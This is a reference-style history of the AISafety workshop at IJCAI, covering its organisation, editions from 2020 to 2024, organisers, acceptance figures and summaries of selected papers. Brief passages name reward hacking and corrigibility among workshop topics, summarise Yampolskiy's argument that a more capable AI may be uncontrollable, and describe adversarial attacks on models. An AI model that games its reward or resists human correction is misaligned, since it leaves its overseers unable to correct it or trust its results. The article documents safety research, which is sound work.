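# The AISafety workshop at IJCAI since 2020

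## What the workshop is and how a meeting runs

The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, or AISafety, is a small academic meeting on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. It began in 2019 as a side event of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main general conferences in AI research, and was held again with the IJCAI conferences of 2020 to 2024. Some of its organisers work in safety engineering, the discipline used to certify aircraft, cars and industrial plant, and others study the risks of AI systems more capable than today's. Each year's workshop, or edition, is named after its IJCAI conference, so the 2020 edition is called AISafety 2020 although it took place in January 2021.

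IJCAI is the name of both the conference and the non-profit corporation, dating from 1969, that runs it. By its own account, IJCAI held the conference every second year until 2015 and has held it annually since 2016, each time with the host country's national AI society or societies as co-sponsors. In some years it holds the conference jointly with a regional one (ECAI for Europe, PRICAI for the Pacific Rim), which explains double names such as IJCAI-ECAI 2026.

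### How a workshop gets its place

A workshop at IJCAI lasts between half a day and two days and takes place just before the main conference. Anyone in the field may propose one. For the conference where AISafety started, IJCAI (2019) wanted each proposal to include a draft call for papers, a plan for the day, a provisional list of reviewers and short CVs of the organisers. There had to be two to four organisers, not all from the same institution. Proposers also had to list related workshops from the previous few years, with submission and attendance figures if they had them.

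A conference committee then chooses among the proposals. It considers the topic's likely interest to an IJCAI audience, the quality of the proposal, whether the topic is distinct from those of the other workshops, the organisers' experience and, for a workshop that has run before, past attendance. It can ask organisers to merge two overlapping proposals.

After accepting a workshop, IJCAI supplies a room, logistics and general publicity. The organisers build the website, advertise, collect and judge the papers, draw up the timetable and moderate on the day. Participants pay a workshop fee, separate from the fee for the main conference, which they need not attend. The organisers of each workshop can give out two free registrations as they like. IJCAI may still cancel a workshop if attendance does not cover its running costs.

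IJCAI kept most of the 2019 wording of these terms for 2026. It also asked for an estimate of the audience, encouraged organisers to show a track record with the IJCAI community, and required every workshop to meet fully in person.

In *IJCAI 2024 Call For Workshop Proposals*, the workshop chairs Hosseini and Lanctot set 5 February as the deadline for proposals, 11 March for decisions and 3 to 5 August for the workshops. Organisers of an accepted workshop therefore had less than five months to find papers, review them and fill a programme. AISafety was one of 35 workshops on IJCAI's published timetable for that summer.

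IJCAI accepts workshops for one conference at a time, so even a series that has run many times, like AISafety, has no permanent place there. Organisers who want to return must submit a new proposal the following winter and compete again, with past attendance now among the criteria. A year's list of workshops doesn't show whether a missing one was never proposed, was rejected, or was merged with another.

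### The first edition

The first AISafety took place in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. It is number 36 in *Workshops*, IJCAI's official list for that year, and one of only two workshops on the list that ran over two days. It had eight organisers, twice the maximum in IJCAI's call, so that limit cannot have been strict. The same eight people edited *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which was published on 30 July, nearly two weeks before the workshop began.

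The organisers came from government research, industry, universities and a non-profit. Huáscar Espinoza worked at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, and Freddy Lecue at Thales, a defence and electronics company. Xiaowei Huang (Liverpool), Han Yu (Nanyang, in Singapore), Cynthia Chen (Hong Kong) and José Hernández-Orallo (Valencia) came from universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge, whose Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) records that it sponsored the event. Richard Mallah came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

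In the call for papers, the AISafety organisers argued that the foundations of traditional safety engineering are inadequate when machine-learning algorithms act in the physical world with growing autonomy and people are no longer involved in the decisions. They did not say which foundations they meant. The usual candidate is the assumption that engineers can specify in advance what each component should do and then check that it does it, which is hard when a component learns its behaviour from training data. The organisers also wanted to connect the problems of present systems with research on much more capable ones, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities rather than skill at one task.

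The call for papers welcomed topics from safety standards, certification and legal liability to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and corrigibility, the property of letting people correct the system or switch it off. It invited work from both engineers who certify braking systems and researchers who worry about AGI, two groups that seldom publish in the same places. The workshop was intended to treat AI, safety engineering, ethics and law as one subject.

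The programme came close to that, though law, which was in the call, appeared in none of the session titles. The four sessions covered safe learning, the safety of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), autonomous vehicles, and value alignment together with ethics and bias. The invited talk was on a safety engineering subject, a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists it under the names of John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. The second day was for the AI Safety Landscape, a separate project that attempted to map the field.

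### SafeAI, the sister workshop

The organisers of AISafety had already held a similar workshop, called SafeAI, in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, less than seven months before Macao. It was part of the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the other big general conference in the field. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) lists five editors on its title page, four of whom went on to edit the Macao volume. The fifth, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, was on the organising committee that AISafety announced for 2020.

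AISafety kept SafeAI's aim and format as well as its people. SafeAI's organisers had asked in their first call for a view of AI and safety engineering taken together with ethical and legal issues. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019) describes short pitches at SafeAI followed by a panel on the papers and the issues they had in common, and the organisers then used the same plan in Macao. SafeAI had also shown that there was demand, with 33 submissions, of which it accepted 12 as papers and another 10 as posters.

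AISafety and SafeAI, its counterpart at AAAI, remained closely linked. All four organisers of SafeAI 2023 also sat on that year's five-member AISafety committee, and the two calls for papers gave authors nearly identical instructions. The workshops issued separate calls and published separate volumes of papers, and they met in different seasons because AAAI is held in winter and IJCAI usually in summer. Given these links, SafeAI's documents are reasonable evidence of how the organisers thought about both workshops.

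*SafeAI Workshop* (2019) is a news item from CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-organised the Honolulu meeting. It gives two reasons for attaching such meetings to general AI conferences rather than holding a separate one. Regular workshops of this kind "embed safety in the wider field" and give good safety research somewhere to appear.

### How papers get in

IJCAI plays no part in choosing the papers. Authors send them to the workshop, whose own programme committee reviews them. In the 2024 call AISafety offered three ways in:

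- a full technical paper of seven to nine pages
- a position paper of five to seven pages, which argues for a view and need not report new results
- a proposal for a technical talk, at most one page long with a short biography of the speaker, and no paper behind it

In 2019 and 2020 the organisers asked for six to seven pages for a full paper and two to four for a position paper. Position papers clearly became more substantial after that, although the page limits are not exactly comparable, because the template changed and the later limits include references.

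Two or three members of the programme committee read each paper. Review is single-blind, so reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors do not learn who reviewed it. Authors may also choose to hide their names. The 2024 committee had 41 members, from universities, companies such as Audi, BMW, Renault, Intel and NVIDIA, and public bodies including NASA. There were 11 submissions that year, which works out to less than one review per member. The committee's breadth probably helped the quality of review more than its size did, since a paper on car perception could go to someone from a carmaker.

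The workshop has a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference, and the organisers are open about this. They welcomed papers that IJCAI had rejected and invited authors to include the reviews they had received there. This gave rejected authors another review, by specialists in safety, and reduced the committee's work.

Accepted papers go into a volume of CEUR-WS, a free online series for the proceedings of computer science workshops. The organisers described it as "archival" in the sense that nobody can remove a paper once it is published. Authors keep their copyright under a licence that lets others reuse the text with credit. The organisers compared the series to arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. The comparison is accurate for copyright and permanence, but the workshop's papers have been peer reviewed.

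By 2023 the calls also let authors keep their accepted papers out of the volume. This matters to anyone who hopes to publish a longer version later, because many journals and conferences refuse work that has already appeared in a formal venue. A CEUR-WS volume is an incomplete record of a meeting, since some authors may have opted out and talks accepted from a one-page proposal have no paper to print.

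### A session, step by step

The fullest description of a meeting is in the preface to the 2024 papers, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). That year's programme had four sessions, each with two papers on a related theme.

1. The session chair introduces the theme and the speakers. The chair also keeps time and decides who speaks from the floor.
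2. The presenters give their papers one after another, with ten minutes each.
3. The session discussant, a person assigned to read the papers beforehand, gives a critical review of them.
4. Presenters, discussant and audience debate the papers together, both one by one and for the problems they share.

Guests give longer talks between the sessions. Invited speakers get 25 minutes and keynote speakers get 45. In 2024, the two keynotes had 90 minutes in total and the eight papers had 80.

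The discussant has read the paper and is responsible for criticising it. This role is unusual at computer science conferences, where most talks end with a few questions from the audience and often nobody in the room has read the paper. SafeAI set out the same roles for its 2021 meeting, and its organisers expected most discussants to be presenters from other sessions or members of the programme committee.

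In SafeAI's 2022 programme, for example, Hernández-Orallo chaired a 55-minute session of three papers on bias, fairness and value alignment. If the speakers kept to ten minutes each, that left about 25 minutes, close to half the session, for the debate and the two discussants, Borja G. Leon of Imperial College London and Mallah.

On the 2021 SafeAI page, the organisers explained why they kept the talks so short. They wanted more debate, to keep people awake and involved through a long day. They told presenters not to worry about having only ten minutes, because a workshop talk "can, at best, be an advert for the paper", and the paper is what lasts. They also warned that longer, more detailed talks might alienate part of an interdisciplinary audience. This last reason seems the strongest, because it follows from the workshop's aim. A forty-minute talk on the proof of a robustness bound would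 lose the lawyers and most of the safety engineers, but they could debate a ten-minute talk on what the bound is for.

The organisers valued the debates more than any other part of the day, but it is harder to judge how well they worked. Pedroza and colleagues call the format "highly interactive" and list every paper and speaker, but they don't report what the discussants objected to or how the authors replied.

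In the opening slides for its 2022 meeting, SafeAI (2022) warned participants that they could probably criticise any of the day's papers harshly, since with so many perspectives present, every author was likely to have missed something important. The organisers still invited criticism, but asked people to "temper" it with constructive discussion.

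## The editions from 2020 to 2024: dates, form, size and organisers

AISafety met online in 2020 and 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, then in person in Vienna in 2022, Macao in 2023 and Jeju in 2024. By 2024 it had gone from two days to one and had a new leading organiser, though most of the other organisers were the same.

### Two editions online

The organisers first announced the 2020 edition of AISafety for 11 and 12 July in Yokohama, with papers due on 15 May. IJCAI, which was holding that year's conference jointly with PRICAI, then postponed the whole event to January 2021 and moved it online. AISafety received two five-hour blocks, from 5 pm to 10 pm Japanese time on 7 January and from 9 am to 2 pm on 8 January.

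These hours were awkward for most of the people involved. In Paris, the first block ran from 9 am to 2 pm, but the second began at 1 am. In New York, the first block began at 3 am and the second ended at midnight. Five of the eight organisers worked in Europe, two in the United States and one in Hong Kong, where both blocks fell at reasonable times.

The organisers published the papers on CEUR-WS as *Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020) on 16 July 2020, four days after the Yokohama meeting would have ended and almost six months before the online one began. This gave participants plenty of time to prepare for the debates, but in January the authors had to defend work they had finished by the previous summer.

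IJCAI was still advertising a full day for the AI Safety Landscape, the mapping project that had filled the second day in Macao. In the published volume, the Landscape is one of four sessions, so it probably took up much less of the meeting than it had in 2019.

The 2021 conference, planned for Montreal, was also held online. AISafety met on 19 and 20 August, and IJCAI lists it from 8 am to 2 pm Montreal time on both days. Most of that year's workshops started at 10 am. AISafety's earlier schedule ran from afternoon to early evening in Europe and ended at 2 am in Hong Kong. The workshop lasted twelve hours in total, two more than the January edition.

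On 19 August 2021, IJCAI workshops on the safety and security of deep learning and on robust and reliable autonomous systems each overlapped with AISafety for four hours. IJCAI prefers workshops on distinct topics, but it evidently accepted several on neighbouring subjects that year.

### Back in person

AISafety met in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022, at the joint IJCAI-ECAI conference. The call for papers had no attendance rule, so the conference's rules are the best guide to whether people could speak remotely.

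IJCAI's *Modes of Participation* describes an in-person conference with a small virtual part for major sponsors and for delegates whose countries' Covid rules kept them from travelling. IJCAI refused to stream talks live because it could not guarantee the quality and because "hybrid sessions are rarely a good experience". Authors in the main tracks could have recorded talks online, but IJCAI offered workshops no online access to recordings and no support for remote interaction. Each workshop's organisers decided whether an absent author could send a short video to be shown in the room. A speaker in Beijing could therefore have appeared at AISafety by video if the organisers agreed, but IJCAI provided no way to answer the discussant live or join the debates that take up much of the workshop.

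For 2023 the AISafety organisers set their own rule that the workshop would be in person only, and they told authors that submitting a paper meant accepting this. In exceptional cases the committee might allow another arrangement, such as having someone already at the conference present the paper.

The organisers repeated the rule for 2024, giving the same two reasons: they could not be sure that online streaming would be available, and they considered the extra work of running a hybrid meeting "not acceptable". They had little choice in 2023, when every IJCAI workshop was fully in person, according to Safe RL Workshop's *Call for papers* (2023).

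The position was less clear in 2024, when AIGOV, a workshop on AI governance held in Jeju on the same day as AISafety, advertised itself as a hybrid event. This may have meant only that people could watch remotely, but it suggests that some kind of hybrid meeting was possible in Jeju. If so, the refusal was at least partly the AISafety organisers' own decision, and the workload is the more convincing of their two reasons. They had run both AISafety and SafeAI online in 2021, so the format itself was no obstacle. The rule excluded authors who could not get the money or a visa for the trip, and the provision for exceptional cases helped them only if they could find a stand-in.

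The papers came out later once the workshop returned to meeting in person. CEUR-WS published the 2021 volume on 28 July, three weeks before the workshop, but published each of the next three volumes after the workshop had taken place. The 2022 volume appeared about seven weeks after the workshop, and the 2024 volume nearly four months after. The 2024 workshop was held on 4 August, the organisers submitted the papers on 21 October, and CEUR-WS published them on 2 December. In their calls for 2020, 2021 and 2022, the organisers said they were preparing a special issue of a journal to follow the workshop, but they stopped mentioning one from 2023.

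### The merger with Safe RL

In 2023, in Macao, AISafety shared its programme with the workshop on safe reinforcement learning (Safe RL), which deals with limiting the harm that systems trained by reward can do. The two workshops had met separately in Vienna in 2022, and IJCAI's *Accepted Workshops* lists them as numbers 18 and 28.

Safe RL's organisers at first planned to meet separately again. Safe RL Workshop's *Safe RL 2023* announced a one-day event with six invited talks, chosen to represent the different approaches to the subject. After the merger, Safe RL had two invited speakers and four contributed ones.

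In Safe RL Workshop's *AI Safety* (2023), a page for their authors, Safe RL's organisers said the two committees had agreed that merging would produce "a more compelling programme". That explains little, and there were probably practical reasons as well. AISafety had given a session to the safety of reinforcement learning as early as 2019, so the organisers of both workshops were looking for some of the same papers and the same audience. IJCAI's power to request mergers, which it restated in its *CALL FOR WORKSHOP PROPOSALS* for 2022, may also have played a part, but Safe RL's organisers mention no such request.

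The merger covered the programme, the timetable and the dates. Each workshop kept its own committee and deadlines and judged its own submissions. Safe RL's papers were due by 8 May and its decisions by 1 June, whereas AISafety's extended dates were 16 May and 5 June. Safe RL asked for anonymised extended abstracts, while AISafety kept its single-blind review.

The arrangement let Safe RL authors, whose papers appeared on their workshop's own website, also publish in the CEUR-WS volume, provided that the work was original, was not under submission elsewhere and followed the CEUR format. A paper in the 2023 volume may therefore have been accepted by either of two committees with different procedures.

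*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (Pedroza, Huang et al., 2023) has fourteen editors, ten from AISafety and four from Safe RL: David Bossens of Southampton, Bettina Könighofer of Graz, Sebastian Tschiatschek of Vienna and Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins. None of the four was on the AISafety committees for 2024, and that year's volume carries only AISafety's name, so the merger seems to have lasted one edition.

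Sources disagree on whether the joint workshop lasted one day or two. Pedroza and colleagues date it 21 and 22 August on the volume's title page and in the abstract of their preface, *The IJCAI-23 joint workshop on artificial intelligence safety and safe reinforcement learning*. Safe RL's organisers gave their authors a single date, 21 August. IJCAI's 2023 *call for workshop proposals* supports a one-day workshop, because it reserved 19 to 21 August for workshops and the main conference followed immediately. A second day on the 22nd would have overlapped with the conference.

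It seems more likely that the workshop took place on a single day, 21 August, though the evidence does not rule out a second. The size of the programme does not require two days. The volume has five sessions, and the 2024 workshop fitted four sessions and three guest talks into one day. The editors submitted the volume five weeks after the event and should have known when it took place, but the title page and the preface come from the same people, so one does not confirm the other.

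### How big the workshop was

Pedroza and colleagues report 11 submissions and 8 accepted papers for the one-day meeting in Jeju on 4 August 2024. They give the acceptance rate as 72%, although 8 out of 11 is closer to 73%. All eight were full papers, and the programme had no posters.

The eight people who ran AISafety 2020 also ran SafeAI 2021, which they held online on 8 February 2021, a month after AISafety's postponed Yokohama edition. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 submissions, four times as many as AISafety received in 2024. The organisers accepted 13 as full papers, one as a talk and 11 as posters.

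SafeAI therefore accepted 29.5% of submissions as full papers and 56.8% overall. The overall rate is the fairer one to compare with AISafety's 72%, because SafeAI could accept a paper that narrowly missed as a poster, and the Jeju workshop had no such option. AISafety's rate was still higher, mostly because it had few submissions and a day to fill. At SafeAI's rate for full papers, the Jeju workshop would have had three papers, too few to fill two of its four sessions. Its high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the papers.

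The difference between 44 and 11 is not enough to show that AISafety had declined, because SafeAI belonged to a different conference, its 2021 meeting required no travel, and the posters gave authors another way to take part. The organisers of AISafety 2024 extended their deadline from 2 May to 10 May. An extension can mean that too few papers have arrived, but AIGOV extended its deadline to the same day, and AISafety had also extended its dates in 2023.

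The number of sessions listed in each volume gives a rough comparison of the AISafety editions. The 2020 and 2021 editions each had four sessions, plus poster papers. The 2022 edition in Vienna had six, two of them for short presentations. The 2023 edition in Macao had five, including one under Safe RL's name, which left four for AISafety's usual subjects. The 2024 edition in Jeju had four, with two papers in each session.

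By this measure, Vienna was the largest edition and Jeju was probably the smallest. Jeju had no posters and no more sessions than the online editions, and it lasted one day while they lasted two. The comparison is crude, because a session can hold two papers or four, and it leaves out attendance. If the workshop did shrink, it shrank after 2022, when pandemic restrictions were already easing. The in-person rule may have put some authors off, but the larger Vienna edition was also held in person. The cost of travelling to East Asia from Europe, where most of the organisers worked, might explain part of the difference.

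### Who ran it

AISafety's calls for papers don't name a chair. The workshop doesn't list its organisers alphabetically, so the first person listed was probably in charge. In 2020 and 2021 that was Huáscar Espinoza, who was also the first editor listed in 2019. From 2022 to 2024 it was Gabriel Pedroza.

Two of the eight organisers of the Macao workshop, Han Yu and Freddy Lecue, had left by 2020. John McDermid of the University of York and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin replaced them.

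Pedroza joined in 2021 as a ninth organiser. He worked at CEA LIST, a technology institute within the CEA, Espinoza's former employer. By then, AISafety listed Espinoza at ECSEL JU, a European public-private partnership that funds research in electronics.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*, SafeAI's February 2022 volume, edited by Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, lists Pedroza first and Espinoza fifth among its editors. The handover therefore came in the six months after AISafety's August 2021 meeting, and the organisers made it in both workshops.

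Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge is listed last among the nine editors of that SafeAI volume. AISafety's call for Vienna, which had a May deadline for papers, lists eight organisers. He is not among them, so he seems to have left the AISafety committee in the first months of 2022. He had been its link with CSER, which sponsored the first edition. After he left, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute was the only organiser from a body concerned mainly with extreme risks.

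In 2023 the group split into an organising committee of five, which ran the workshop, and a steering committee of five: Espinoza, Castillo-Effen, José Hernández-Orallo, Mallah and McDermid. The organising committee had two newcomers, Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University and Nikolaos Matragkas of CEA LIST. By this time Pedroza had moved to Ansys, an engineering software company.

The 2024 AISafety organising committee had four members, Pedroza, Xiaowei Huang, Cynthia Chen and another newcomer, Fabio Arnez of CEA LIST, and was the first to meet IJCAI's limit of four. Matragkas left, and Theodorou, now in Barcelona, joined the steering committee, bringing it to six members.

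Theodorou and Arnez had both reviewed papers for SafeAI 2021, Theodorou as a member of its programme committee and Arnez as an additional reviewer. The organisers thus found at least some of their successors among existing reviewers.

CEA LIST, or the CEA more broadly, had someone on the organising committee every year. Espinoza was followed by Pedroza in 2021, Matragkas in 2023 and Arnez in 2024. When one of them changed employer, that person stayed on the committee and a colleague from the institute soon joined. This looks like a standing commitment by the institute, although neither the institute nor the workshop describes it as one.

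Chen submitted the papers to CEUR-WS for all five editions, first from Hong Kong and then from ETH Zurich. Of the eight people who organised the 2020 edition, Chen and Huang were still organising the workshop in 2024, five had moved to the steering committee, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was on neither committee.

| Edition | Place | Form | Days | Sessions and papers | First-listed organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
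| 2020 | Planned for Yokohama | Online | 7–8 January 2021 | 4 sessions and posters | Espinoza |
| 2021 | Planned for Montreal | Online | 19–20 August 2021 | 4 sessions and posters | Espinoza |
| 2022 | Vienna | In person; recorded talks at the organisers' discretion | 24–25 July 2022 | 6 sessions, 2 of them for short presentations | Pedroza |
| 2023 | Macao | In person, joint with Safe RL | 21 August 2023 (21–22 August in the proceedings) | 5 sessions, 1 of them Safe RL | Pedroza |
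| 2024 | Jeju | In person | 4 August 2024 | 4 sessions; 8 papers from 11 submissions | Pedroza |

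## What the papers and talks were about, and how the emphasis moved

AISafety's organisers asked for nearly the same subjects every year from 2020 to 2024, but the subjects of the papers they published changed more. Most papers each year were about making machine-learning systems reliable. In 2020 and 2021, a minority dealt with idealised agents or with AI far more capable than today's, but no paper in the 2023 or 2024 volumes has a title about either subject.

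### What the organisers asked for

The 2020 AISafety call included ten questions and a list of 18 topics, which ranged from system architectures, runtime monitoring (checking a system while it operates) and safety standards to reward hacking, corrigibility and the safety of AGI. The organisers repeated the list in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and kept all 18 topics in 2024 with small changes of wording.

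The questions were almost as stable. One, whether engineers need to specify "bounded morality", disappeared in 2022 and came back in 2024. The calls do not define the term, which presumably means a limited set of moral rules suited to a system's job.

The 2024 call has the only substantial additions. AISafety now asked how to safeguard generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and warned of their "harmful or untruthful responses". It also added three topics:

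- detecting and reducing safety risks
- mixed-initiative control, in which a person and a machine share control of a task
- ways of complying with recent AI regulations and standards

These additions came late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but AISafety's 2023 call listed the same questions and topics as the 2022 call. The calls are therefore a poor guide to what people were working on. A topic such as corrigibility could stay on the list whether or not anyone submitted a paper about it.

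### The AI Safety Landscape

The only thing the organisers removed permanently was the category of position papers for the AI Safety Landscape, a project to map the field. Both AISafety and SafeAI invited these papers in 2020. The aim was to agree on the field's needs, open problems and available methods, as a step towards a shared body of knowledge. This was sensible for a workshop whose participants came from disciplines with different vocabularies.

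The *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only one paper in the Landscape session, *Safety of Artificial Intelligence: A Collaborative Model*, by Yan Jia and John McDermid, one of the organisers. The 2021 call no longer included the Landscape category, and no later session used the name.

### The sessions

| Edition | Session themes |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Adversarial machine learning; AI Safety Landscape; safe and value-aligned learning in decision making; testing and runtime monitoring of neural networks |
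| 2021 | Trustworthiness of knowledge-based AI; robustness of machine learning; perception and adversarial attacks; qualification and certification |
| 2022 | Ethics (fairness, bias and accountability); safety assessment; machine learning for safety-critical AI; robustness, criticality and uncertainty; robustness, generative models and adversarial learning; accuracy, diversity, causality and optimisation |
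| 2023 | Out-of-distribution and "unknown unknown" detection; robustness, adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning; governance, policy and value alignment; Safe RL; trustworthiness, explainability and testing |
| 2024 | Safety assessment; adversarial learning, security and privacy; safety of generative AI; resilience to noise and soft errors |

All five editions included work on robustness, which means that a system keeps working when its inputs or hardware are not what its designers expected. Much of this work concerns adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model. The first paper of the 2020 edition was about attacks that change a single pixel of an image.

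Some groups returned with follow-up work. In 2021 a team including Michael Paulitsch of Intel and Karthik Pattabiraman presented a safety case for neural networks that tolerate hardware faults. Their method checks the range of the numbers passing through the network, because one flipped bit in memory can turn a small number into an enormous one. In 2024 three members of that team presented *Global Clipper*, on protecting newer, transformer-based object-detection models.

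Out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, has a similar history. Karsten Roscher co-wrote a 2020 paper on whether a model's own estimate of its uncertainty is enough to detect such inputs, and another paper on the subject in 2023. By 2024 Simmons, Pollano and Chaudhuri were applying out-of-distribution detection to text. Generative models appeared in a session title in 2022, two years before the organisers mentioned them in a call for papers.

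### 2020: taking money from a decision theory

The paper furthest from engineering in the 2020 volume was a poster by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The journal version, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), argues against causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published the article online on 23 January 2021, two weeks after the workshop.

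The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent gets box 1 in any case and may also take box 2, which holds a small sum. An accurate predictor has put a large sum in box 1 only if she predicted that the agent would leave box 2. CDT recommends taking both boxes because the choice can no longer affect their contents, but agents who follow this advice usually find box 1 empty.

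Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the predictor into a seller. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her predictions are right with probability 0.75.

A buyer who follows CDT treats the boxes' contents as fixed. The seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one has money in it. The probabilities he assigns to finding $3 in each box must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, more than the $0 he gets by declining, so he buys it.

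But whichever box he buys, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. He finds $3 only when she was wrong, so the purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to him on average, and the seller gains the 25 cents he loses.

In a second version, the buyer can first pay to avoid the offer. *More troublesome sequential choices*, a reply on Schwarz's blog, gives the price as $0.20. The CDT buyer expects to accept the offer and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He has now lost money for certain, although he could have kept all of it by refusing to pay and then not buying.

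Defenders of CDT can say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. This reply is weaker against the seller, because anyone can decline her boxes and lose nothing, whatever she predicted. Another defence is to let the buyer choose by tossing a coin, which would make him harder to predict, but the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she expects a coin toss.

The accurate prediction is easier to imagine when the buyer is a computer program, since the seller could run a copy of the program beforehand. This makes the paper somewhat relevant to AI, but its argument is about rational choice in general and has not ended the debate. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still discusses Newcomb's problem.

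### 2021: two ideas of what safety requires

dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* lists *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Roman Yampolskiy, among the posters. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people cannot fully control an AI system more capable than they are. One of his arguments is a paradox. Suppose a system must carry out every order, and someone orders it to disobey. Whether it obeys or not, it fails to do as it was told.

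The paradox shows that no system can follow every possible order, but it matters little for practical control, because a machine that cannot obey one self-contradictory order might still shut down whenever someone asks. Yampolskiy's more serious argument is that people may be unable to predict or verify what a more capable system will do.

The certification session of the same edition included *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components*, by Michael Klaes and colleagues. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a risk acceptance criterion defines what counts as safe enough.

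Safety engineers commonly use two kinds of criteria. One is a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The other requires the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A component can meet the limit even if its developer ignored a practicable improvement, and it can still fail too often after the developer has taken every practicable measure. This is a good reason to base the safety argument on both.

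The two papers almost contradict each other. Klaes and colleagues assume that an engineer can bound and argue about the risk of an AI component, which is plausible for a part with one narrow function. Yampolskiy denies that anyone could do this for a system of general and superior ability. Both could be right about their own kind of system, and a workshop that wanted to connect the two fields needed to find the boundary between them.

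### 2022: from principles to requirements

The ethics session in Vienna dealt with fairness, bias and accountability. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022), a paper from that edition, addresses the difficulty of putting ethics guidelines into practice. Guidelines such as the European Commission's for trustworthy AI name values like privacy and transparency, but they are too general for a buyer to use in deciding whether to accept a particular product.

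The Responsible AI Norms (RAIN) framework breaks a guideline down into specific norms. Each norm links a value, a group of stakeholders, and a feature of the system that threatens the value for that group. For example, the handling of personal data threatens data governance for end users.

Experts first go through the guideline and split each broad value into single concerns. Privacy becomes the right to privacy, data protection and data governance. The experts then look for threats the guideline missed by considering every combination of value, group and feature. This is a lot of work, since the three parts of privacy alone give 72 combinations in the paper's example, which has six features and four groups. But the experts need to do it only once for each kind of technology, and others can reuse the result.

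To assess a product, a team lists its features and tests only the norms that apply to those features. Each violation gets a grade, and the overall grade for a value is the worst grade among its violations. Brännström and colleagues chose this rule so that a developer could not make up for a major failure by doing well on something minor.

In the paper's example, a public body is considering a voice-controlled home system for the care of elderly people. The system meets national safety standards, but it sends recordings outside the home to be processed for marketing data. It gets a poor grade for privacy, and the public body rejects it. The developer could improve the grade by processing the recordings in the home, which is an ordinary technical and business problem. The example is invented and field tests were left for later, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that two teams would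 reach the same grades.

### 2023: guarantees for unfamiliar inputs

dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* puts *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out Of Distribution*, by Nicola Franco and colleagues, first in the opening session. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful only if an attacker cannot get around it. Someone might otherwise alter a strange image slightly so that the model classifies it with confidence.

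Smoothing limits how much a small alteration to an input can affect a model's answer. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and combines the model's answers. The noise blurs small differences, so the combined answer can change only gradually as the input changes, and one can calculate how large an alteration would be needed to overturn it. Noise also makes images harder to classify, so this version first cleans each copy with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to remove noise. The guarantee covers only alterations below the calculated size. An engineer writing an assurance case can use such a bound more easily than a report that the known attacks failed.

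### 2024: detecting machine-written text

*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) studied detectors that need no training on examples. Most of these use the probability a language model assigns to each word given the words before it, which tends to be high in machine-written text.

The weakness is that the detector normally does not see the prompt the chatbot was given. A story about a capybara astronomer looks improbable unless you know that somebody asked for it. Taguchi and colleagues measured how much this matters for ten detectors. They had Meta's chatbot model Llama 2 summarize news articles, and compared the summaries with 200 human-written texts from the same news collection. Most of the detectors used an older model, GPT-2 XL, to calculate the probabilities.

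Each detector's score is its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without the prompt, the well-known detector DetectGPT scored 0.453, simple log-likelihood scored 0.474, and Binoculars scored highest at 0.877. With the prompt, all ten detectors scored between 0.934 and 1.000.

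The scores without the prompt are more reliable. In the other condition, the researchers gave the detector prompts for only the machine-written texts. This raised the likelihood of those texts alone, which probably explains some of the near-perfect separation between the two groups. In real use, nobody would know in advance which texts had a prompt.

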